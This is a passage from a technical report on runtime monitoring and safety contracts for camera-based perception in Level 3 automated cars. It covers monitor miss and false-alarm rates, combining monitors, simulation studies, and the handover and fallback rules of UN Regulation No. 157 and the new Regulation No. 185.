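The last row concerns a weakness of the formula, which uses the average failure rate over all breaks even though the breaks that a monitor misses may be unusually dangerous. For example, a drop directly in front of the distant car is easy to overlook in the image and also hides the car from the network. Where such cases are likely, engineers should use the failure rate for undetected breaks only. The formula also leaves out detected breaks, which is correct only if every deactivation after an alarm succeeds.

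Engineers also need evidence for the monitor's miss rate. By the 3/n rule, they need about 300 independent breaks, all detected, to show that the monitor misses at most 1 per cent of them. If breaks occur in one approach in a thousand, recording 300 would take about 300,000 approaches, so engineers would have to create most of them with artificial dirt, fog chambers or simulation. The result then depends on whether the artificial breaks resemble real ones.

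### How many alarms are false

A monitor that detects nearly every break may still be unusable if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose the monitor makes one decision per minute. The assumptions are broken in 0.1 per cent of minutes, the monitor detects 99 per cent of these, and it raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the other minutes. Over 100,000 minutes of driving:

- The assumptions are broken in 100 minutes, and the monitor raises an alarm in 99 of them.
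- The assumptions hold in 99,900 minutes, and the monitor raises an alarm in about 100 of them.

About half of all alarms are therefore false, even though the monitor is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The driver gets a false alarm roughly every 17 hours, or about every 2,200 km at 130 km/h.

The share of false alarms can be much higher if breaks last longer than a minute. A ten-minute fog bank counts as ten broken minutes, but the vehicle needs only one alarm to end automated driving. If every break lasts ten minutes and the false alarms are isolated, there are about ten justified alarms for every 100 false ones.

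The rate at which the monitor makes decisions also affects how often it raises false alarms. At 30 frames per second, a monitor that judged every frame independently would make 1,800 decisions a minute. To limit false alarms to 0.1 per cent of minutes, it could raise only one in 1.8 million frames. Monitors can combine many frames before deciding, but this delays the alarm.

Research results are often far from such rates. One common measure listed by Ferreira and colleagues is the share of bad inputs a monitor detects when it accepts 95 per cent of good ones. Rejecting the other 5 per cent would mean a false alarm every 20 minutes with one decision per minute, and 1.5 false alarms per second with one decision per frame. A monitor can therefore score well on this measure and still raise more false alarms than a driver might tolerate.

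### Combining the monitors

The example contract has nine assumptions, each with its own monitor. If each monitor independently raised a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of minutes, the driver would get a false alarm in less than two hours on average. The vehicle therefore needs a better rule than ending automated driving whenever any monitor raises an alarm.

Monitors can raise fewer alarms by ignoring assumptions that do not matter at the moment. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose an "assumption effect analysis" for this in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. For each assumption, engineers work out when a violation could endanger the system. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. When the vehicle has detected no obstacle, a missed obstacle matters but an error in the measured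 distance to obstacles does not. When it has detected one, the distance matters. The formula in the paper assigns the assumptions about missed and falsely reported obstacles to the wrong cases, but the explanation in the text assigns them correctly.

A monitor can also report a confidence between 0 and 1 that its assumption holds, instead of yes or no. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, tested several ways to combine these values. The simplest is to multiply them. If one monitor is 90 per cent confident that the image is sharp and another is 80 per cent confident that the camera is aligned, the combined confidence that both assumptions hold is 72 per cent. This is correct only if the assumptions are independent and both monitors are calibrated. Averaging the same values gives 85 per cent. An average can also hide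 a serious problem, since 99 per cent and 20 per cent average about 60 per cent, while their product is about 20 per cent.

The experiments used two simulated systems with neural network controllers. One was a "mountain car", a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to gather speed to climb a hill. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline. For each system, one monitor estimated whether it was in a state for which the safety proof held, and another checked whether its behaviour matched the model used in the proof. The data came from 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle.

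The table shows how well each value predicted whether the system would stay safe. The calibration error is the average difference between the stated confidence and the frequency of safe outcomes. The separation score is the probability that a safe case receives a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Confidence value | Car: calibration error | Car: separation | Underwater vehicle: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: separation |
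|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.74 | 0.188 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression (weights fitted to data) | 0.129 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.83 |

For the car, the product had roughly half the calibration error of the single monitors. For the underwater vehicle, it was only slightly better than the state monitor alone, by less than the variation between test runs. Logistic regression did better there, but it needs data in which both monitors and both assumptions appear together. Such data would be hard to collect for rare combinations, such as a tilted camera in fog.

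The product can also overestimate the probability that both assumptions hold. Ruchkin and colleagues proved a lower limit on that probability for a given value of the product. For two perfectly calibrated monitors, the limit is only 0.25 when the product is 0.5, but 0.98 when it is 0.99, so high values are more reliable than middling ones. Even so, calibration errors of around 0.1 are far too large to support the 1 per cent miss rate in the calculation above. These results support combining monitors, but they come from systems much simpler than a car on a motorway.

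### Tests against real errors

Published results for monitors are hard to compare. Ferreira and colleagues found that researchers use different datasets and measures, and that their results conflict. Many test sets combine images of classes the network has learned with a separate collection showing other classes. The monitor then has to tell the two collections apart, which may be much easier than recognising an error on a road. In an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, several methods performed worse than their original papers suggested. When tested there against the network's actual mistakes, most monitors based on out-of-distribution detection produced many false alarms and missed many errors.

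Ferreira and colleagues also point out that researchers should judge a monitor by its effect on the whole vehicle. Researchers can run the same simulated scenes with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulation revealed safety violations that had not appeared in tests of the component alone.

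The benchmark by Salvi and colleagues is closer to the example contract because it includes missed cars directly ahead. They tested their monitor and several alternatives on street images within the ODD they had derived, using a monitor that raised alarms at random as a baseline. The table's shares of errors caught are calculated from their results.

| Monitor | Share of all misses caught | Unnecessary alarms, share of images | Share of hazardous misses caught | Unnecessary alarms, share of images |
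|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 24% | 40% | 43% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 21% | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 7% | 5% | 85% | 77% |
| Monitor by Salvi and colleagues | 4% | 1% | 0% | 3% |

The first pair of columns counts every missed object as an error, while the second counts only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car. As Salvi and colleagues emphasise, their monitor hardly reduces availability. But it caught none of the hazardous misses, so the results do not support their conclusion that it can improve safety. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses, but only by unnecessarily rejecting about three-quarters of all images.

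The percentages in the fourth column are based on only about ten cases, because hazardous misses occurred in about half a per cent of the roughly 2,300 images. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to gain because they had already excluded the worst conditions from the ODD. That may explain part of the result, but the detector still missed objects in about 40 per cent of the remaining images. Weather, time of day and image quality are apparently poor predictors of whether the network will miss a particular car.

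### When the network improves and the monitor gets worse

Even a well-tested monitor can become less effective after an update to the component it monitors. In the earlier example, a radar check catches 90 per cent of a network's misses, leaving one missed car in 10,000. An update might halve the network's misses, from one car in 1,000 to one in 2,000. If the remaining misses are also harder for the radar, and the check catches only 70 per cent of them, the vehicle will miss 1.5 cars in 10,000 and be less safe than before the update.

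Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, observed this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network drove a car directly from sensor data. A separate monitor detected obstacles using lidar and conventional software, and braked when a collision was imminent. Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios with varying numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. They recorded each drive without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor allowed to brake in the last two seconds before a crash. Coverage is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

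| Traffic | Network version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version was clearly safer than the second by itself, but with the monitor it crashed slightly more often in normal traffic and 18 per cent more often with twice as many vehicles. It had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones that the monitor could not prevent. Engineers who applied the coverage measured on the second version to the fifth would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39 per cent.

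The simulated car crashed every few kilometres at speeds of up to 50 km/h. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is in real vehicles. Their monitor also checked the vehicle's actions rather than its camera images. The same reasoning applies to the second term of the failure bound when a monitor checks the example contract's assumptions, because a new network may fail in different conditions, which the old monitor may not detect. A carmaker therefore has to test the network and its monitors together after every update.

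Data from vehicles in use can help with these repeated tests. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate record of the network's successes and failures in each. The method expresses the remaining uncertainty as

u = W / (n + W)

where n is the number of recorded outcomes and W is usually 2 when each outcome is a success or a failure. After eight approaches in night rain, the uncertainty is 20 per cent. After 198 it is 1 per cent. A carmaker can then see where it has little evidence, even if the overall record looks good.

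The vehicle's sensors may not identify the driving situation with certainty. If they indicate rain with a probability of 70 per cent, the method adds 0.7 of the outcome to the record for rain and 0.3 to the record for dry weather. The method therefore does not have to choose one condition, but splitting the outcome blurs the difference between them. A miss that happened in rain makes the network look slightly worse in dry weather and better in rain than it was. Someone must also establish whether the network was right, for example from later frames, so the records can improve the monitor for future drives but cannot be used to warn the driver during the current one.

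## Deactivation after a broken assumption

A Level 3 car cannot switch off its automation the moment a monitor raises an alarm, because the driver may be reading. If the car's heading is one degree off at 130 km/h, it drifts sideways 0.63 m every second. With nobody steering, a 1.8 m wide car would leave a 3.6 m wide lane in about 1.4 s. The automation therefore has to keep steering and braking until the driver is ready, even though its camera images no longer meet the contract's assumptions.

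### Twenty seconds from the violation to a standstill

Suppose a lorry throws muddy water onto the windscreen in front of the camera. The image check detects the blur within half a second and takes another half second to confirm that it persists, since a splash that the wipers clear at once needs no handover. The automation then issues a transition demand. If the driver takes over, automated driving ends. Otherwise the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre and stops.

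*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver's input. If the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand, the minimum risk manoeuvre may start no earlier than 10 s after the demand begins, and the car should then brake at no more than 4 m/s². The detection and confirmation times in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Time | Distance from 130 km/h |
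|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 s | 18 m |
| Confirmation | 0.5 s | 18 m |
| Transition demand, no response | 10 s | 361 m |
| Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² | 9 s | 163 m |
| Total | 20 s | 560 m |

The car travels nearly four times the 150 m range of the example contract, and the camera may be useless the whole way. The car covers most of this distance at full speed during the handover. The regulation lets it slow down in this phase but allows it to stop only if the situation requires it. Braking at 2 m/s² from the start of the demand would reduce the speed to 58 km/h after 10 s. The car would then stop about 290 m after the demand instead of 524 m, but the traffic behind would have to react to a car that slows for no visible reason.

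### Handover rules in Regulation No. 157

The timing of the demand depends on whether the event is known in advance. Before a motorway exit, the automation must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds, which at 130 km/h means at least 524 m ahead. For unplanned events, such as bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects them.

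The demand begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It must become more insistent within 4 s and, if the car is moving, must then include vibration or a similar physical warning. Built-in screens stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the demand starts. If the driver responds only by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. After the handover, the car must not switch to Level 2 assistance automatically, but emergency braking must remain available.

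A minimum risk manoeuvre should end where stopping carries the least risk in the circumstances. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so that the car can reach the hard shoulder. But the car may change lanes only if it has adequate sensing to the front, side and rear, and no failure makes the lane change unsafe. A car that has lost its front camera may therefore have to stop in its lane. After a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the manoeuvre may begin immediately.

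These rules date from a major amendment that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks changes to vehicle regulations, lists four later supplements, which mostly clarify the text. The fourth, adopted in June 2025, also restricts where cars may change lanes in normal operation.

### A contract for driving without the camera

Once the water covers the camera, the example contract guarantees nothing, yet the car still has to avoid a stationary car in its lane. The carmaker therefore needs a fallback contract for the interval, with a weaker guarantee and assumptions that remain true without the camera. An illustrative version might look like this:

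| Assumption | Limit | Why it can survive the loss of the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Reports a stationary car in the lane from 80 m | Separate sensor that does not need a clear windscreen |
| Map and position | Course of the lane known for 600 m, lateral position within 0.3 m | Stored map, satellite positioning and wheel sensors |
| Remembered tracks | From frames that still met the image limits, at most 5 s old | Recorded before the violation |
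| Speed | At most 78 km/h beyond the remembered stretch of road | The automation controls it |

If its assumptions hold, the fallback contract guarantees that the car stays in its lane and stops before reaching any stationary car. This guarantee lasts until the driver takes over or the car has stopped. It does not cover pallets or people, which reflect radar less well than cars.

The radar's range sets the speed limit. With a delay of 1 s and braking at 4 m/s², a car travelling at 78 km/h can stop within 80 m. Until it has slowed to that speed, it depends on what the camera recorded before the splash. If the last good frame showed 150 m of clear lane, 114 m remain after the car has travelled for 1 s at 130 km/h during detection and confirmation. Slowing from 130 to 78 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 3.6 s and 105 m, leaving 9 m to spare. If detection and confirmation took 2 s, only 78 m would remain,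 and the car would still be travelling at 94 km/h when it reached road the camera had not recorded. The fallback contract should therefore also include the monitor's confirmation time.

The calculation leaves out changes in the scene. Another vehicle may pull into the remembered stretch, so the radar has to monitor moving traffic from the start. Stationary objects are harder for radar. A broken-down car and a bridge over the road have the same speed, so a radar with poor height resolution may confuse them. Heavy spray can weaken both sensors at once.

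How reliable does the fallback have to be? Suppose that the automation hands back control once every 1,000 km, counting false alarms, and that a stationary car is in the lane once every 10,000 km. After the violation, the car in the example travels about 340 m before it stops, including the part at 78 km/h. Over 100 million km, this gives:

- Under the example contract, the car meets about 10,000 stationary cars. At one miss in a million, the expected number of misses is 0.01.
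- Under the fallback contract, it drives about 34,000 km and meets between three and four stationary cars. If it misses one in 100, the expected number of misses is 0.034.

A fallback that misses one car in 100 would add more than three times as many misses as the main contract allows, even though it applies to only 0.034 per cent of the distance. To add no more than the main contract's allowance of 0.01, it may miss at most about one car in 340. By the 3/n rule, testers could demonstrate that rate with about 1,000 independent encounters without a miss, compared with three million for the main contract.

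The result assumes that violations and stationary cars are unrelated, but fog causes both. If stationary cars are ten times as common where the automation hands back control, the fallback can miss at most one in 3,400 of them.

### How long drivers take

In experiments, most drivers take over within 10 s, but some need much longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control in situations without danger. When they had been watching the automation, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 s, with a median of 4.6 s. When they had been reading, the median was 6.1 s and the slowest took 21 s. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 220 m in 6.1 s. After 21 s, a car following the shortest sequence in the regulation would already have stopped.

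The sample was small, and the scenarios didn't require the drivers to hurry. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies and found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they hold a device such as a phone. It also found that takeover times vary more when the average is longer, so the conditions that slow a typical driver delay the slowest drivers even more. Carmakers should therefore plan the fallback for a driver who doesn't respond at all.

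There seems to be no public figure for how often customers' Level 3 cars hand back control. California collected reports of "disengagements", in which a test vehicle's automation was switched off, but these came from test drivers. The California DMV supported replacing them with reports of system failures that affect driving in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. Commenters had argued that the old reports included many routine deactivations with no bearing on safety. A handover after the monitor correctly detects fog is one such deactivation, and a car with a poor monitor might hand over less often because the monitor misses the fog.

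Regulation No. 157 requires each car to record such events. A footnote in its text mentions a proposal for a storage capacity of 2,500 time stamps, to cover six months of use. That is about 14 a day, but it includes every activation and deactivation by the driver, so it isn't an estimate of how often the automation hands back control.

### Slowing down, handing back or staying off

The regulation also requires a strategy for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. Its examples are preventing activation, handing control back to the driver, and reducing speed. Preventing activation carries the least risk because the driver is already driving, but it works only for violations that the car can detect beforehand, such as a changed network or a camera that fails its calibration. To check range, the regulation suggests confirming that the system has detected an object at the declared distance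 at least once since the car started.

Reducing speed avoids a handover and keeps the automation available. The regulation sets a minimum detection range for each top speed:

| Top speed | Minimum detection range |
|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m |
| 90 km/h | 75 m |
| 110 km/h | 110 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m |

If haze cuts the range from 150 to 75 m, the car can slow to 90 km/h, about the speed of the lorries around it. Suppose the haze affects 12 minutes of a one-hour drive at 130 km/h. Slowing down for the haze makes the drive about five minutes longer, and the driver can keep reading. If the automation hands back control instead, the driver has to drive for 12 minutes, and the car spends one interval under the fallback contract. A carmaker could avoid that interval by refusing activation when haze is forecast, but the driver would then lose the whole hour of automated driving.

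The lower speed is safe only if engineers know how far away the network can detect objects in haze of that density, and the guarantee has to cover each range, with separate tests for each. Slowing down doesn't help when the error is unrelated to range. A camera that points too far down gives wrong distances at any speed, and a faulty computer may produce no object list at all.

The 150 m in the last row of the table is the distance at which the system recognises a target and generates a control signal, whereas the 150 m in the example contract is the distance at which the camera records the car. The camera, perception and planner then need 0.6 s, or about 22 m at 130 km/h. To meet the regulation at that speed, the camera would have to provide a usable image of the car from about 172 m, where the car is only 35 pixels wide. The example also relies on braking at 6 m/s², which the regulation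 classifies as an emergency manoeuvre because it exceeds 5 m/s².

The response can therefore differ for each assumption in the example contract:

| Violation | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network differs from the tested version | Refuse activation | Detected before the drive |
| Motorway ends | Planned transition demand | Shown on the map |
| Vehicle ahead blocks the view | Larger gap or lower speed | Too frequent for a handover |
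| Moderate haze | Lower speed | Network still works at a shorter range |
| Camera covered | Transition demand and fallback contract | No usable image |
| Main computer fails | Minimum risk manoeuvre on a second computer | Main computer cannot continue driving |

### Switching near a limit

Near a limit, small changes in a measurement can make the automation switch repeatedly between available and unavailable. At dusk, the light may vary between 950 and 1,050 lux as the car passes trees and bridges. With a single limit of 1,000 lux, the automation could issue a transition demand, become available again a minute later and then issue another. Each handover exposes the car to the fallback interval again, and a driver who gets several demands in a row may start to respond carelessly.

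Engineers usually prevent this with hysteresis, setting different limits for leaving a state and returning to it. For instance, the automation might hand back control below 1,000 lux and become available again only after the light has stayed above 1,500 lux for five minutes. The same method works for speed, where the car slows quickly when the visible range falls and speeds up slowly when it recovers. The car loses some automated driving time in acceptable light, but it switches far less often.

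The limit for leaving should also lie inside the range the engineers tested. If the network has met its guarantee down to 800 lux and the light falls by 100 lux a minute, a demand at 1,000 lux leaves two minutes before the light drops below the tested range. The 20-second sequence then takes place while the main contract still holds, so the car doesn't need the fallback contract. This is the best way to handle gradual changes, but it doesn't help with sudden ones, such as a splash of mud.

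Regulation No. 157 is stricter after a minimum risk manoeuvre, when the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the car. The June 2025 supplement changed some of the wording about restarts, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation does not require a restart after an ordinary takeover, so the carmaker has to set a wait before reactivation. In both cases, the system activates only when the driver deliberately switches it on.

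### Regulation No. 185

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems extends beyond lane keeping and includes vehicles that need no driver as a fallback. The UN's vehicle regulation forum approved it in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but it was not yet in force in early October. According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, the draft, numbered 185, counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months, and it takes effect on the date of adoption. There are 62 parties, so 13 would have to object to stop it. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expects it to enter into force in January 2027, and the parties that took part in the June vote supported it unanimously.

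The new regulation relies less on fixed tests with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces a meeting report in which the co-chair says the regulation relies more on the carmaker's safety management, the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring of vehicles in use. A safety contract could fit this approach well, because it gives the safety case specific claims and the monitoring specific conditions to check.

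AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor summary, says that systems that need a driver as fallback must verify the driver's readiness before transferring control. If the driver doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this as a full stop with the parking brake on, for example in the lane, on the shoulder or after leaving the highway. The guidance doesn't specify how the vehicle should reach that state, so the carmaker would still have to choose the assumptions of its fallback contract.

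Regulation No. 157 will continue alongside the new regulation. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if they already have approval under the new one.

### From field records to a revised contract

The recorder that Regulation No. 157 requires stores the time of each transition demand, the software version and a reason, such as a planned event, an unplanned event or a system failure. These records help establish who was driving at the time of an accident, but they are too coarse for revising a contract, because fog, glare and a fallen load can all appear as an "unplanned event". The carmaker needs its own log of the assumption that failed, the measured value, the frames before and after the alarm, and the network's output.

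Suppose that the limit on glare causes half of all handovers in a fleet. The network can keep running in the background after the driver has taken over, so the log can include approaches to stationary cars in stronger glare than the contract permits. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent approaches without a miss in one band of glare would put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the miss rate there. That is far too weak for the main contract, which allows one miss in a million, but it might justify collecting more data. The engineers may also find that the network works well in strong glare only at shorter distances. They can then relax the glare limit only at lower speeds.

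If the evidence is strong enough to relax an assumption and keep the guarantee, the new contract refines the old one, and the proof for the whole vehicle remains valid. If an assumption has to be tightened, for example because the records show that the network misses dark cars at lower levels of glare than the old contract assumed, the new contract covers fewer situations and does not refine the old one. The engineers then have to check whether the vehicle's other contracts still fit and whether the extra handovers are acceptable.

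Misses that occur while every assumption holds are the most important records, because the contract allows hardly any of them. They may come from a condition that nobody listed, such as an unusual load on the car ahead. If a monitor can detect the condition, the engineers can add an assumption that rules it out. If not, they have to retrain the network or add another sensor, because an assumption that no monitor can check would exclude these misses from the guarantee without making the car safer.

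Such misses do not trigger an alarm, so the carmaker also needs the recording triggers used in silent operation, such as hard braking, and a random sample of uneventful driving. If the analysis leads to a change in the approved system, the carmaker must notify the approval authority, which decides whether the change needs further tests or a new approval.
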